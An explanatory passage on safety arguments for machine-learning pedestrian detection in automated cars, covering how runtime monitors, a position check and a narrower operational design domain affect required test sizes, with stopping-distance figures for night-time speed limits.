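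| Included in the argument | Limit with perfect labels | Limit with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| The car is outside its domain 0.05% of the time and always fails there | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| A monitor that caught 85 of 200 failures in a test | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| A satellite position check that detects when the car leaves Germany | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The monitor and the position check raise the limit in the last column from 0.05% to 0.15%. This reduces the smallest test needed to show that the limit is met, assuming no misses, from about 18,400 images to 6,100.

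The saving is justified only if the developer can measure how well each safeguard works. For the monitor, this requires a test with enough failures. The monitor caught 85 of 200 failures, or 42.5%, but at the required confidence the developer can count on it to catch only 30%. For the position check, Kläs and colleagues assume that border crossings cause half of the use outside the domain and that the check detects 99% of these crossings.

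They do not give numerical credit to software that judges whether an image resembles the test data, such as SMIRK's second network. Measuring how many unfamiliar images such software catches would require a representative sample of everything outside the domain, which nobody can collect. The software is still worth having as a last line of defence.

Hawkins and colleagues also allow a less demanding requirement for a learned component when a conventional component provides redundancy. How far the requirement can be relaxed depends on how rarely the two fail together.

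Narrowing the operational design domain works best for conditions that the car can detect without the component under test. A car can detect darkness with a clock and a light sensor, so a developer without night data could switch off automatic braking at night. The developer could not exclude children this way, because no sensor can rule out that a child will appear.

Switching off at night would also remove the protection when pedestrians need it most, and it would not satisfy the 2024 US braking rule.

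Limiting an automated car to a lower speed at night is often a better compromise. With a delay of one second and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 46 metres to stop from 70 km/h but only 20 metres from 40 km/h. At the lower speed, the developer has to show that the component detects pedestrians in the dark at 20 metres, where they look larger and the headlights reach them more easily. The car can record more night data at this speed, and the developer can raise the limit once those data support a safety claim for a higher one.
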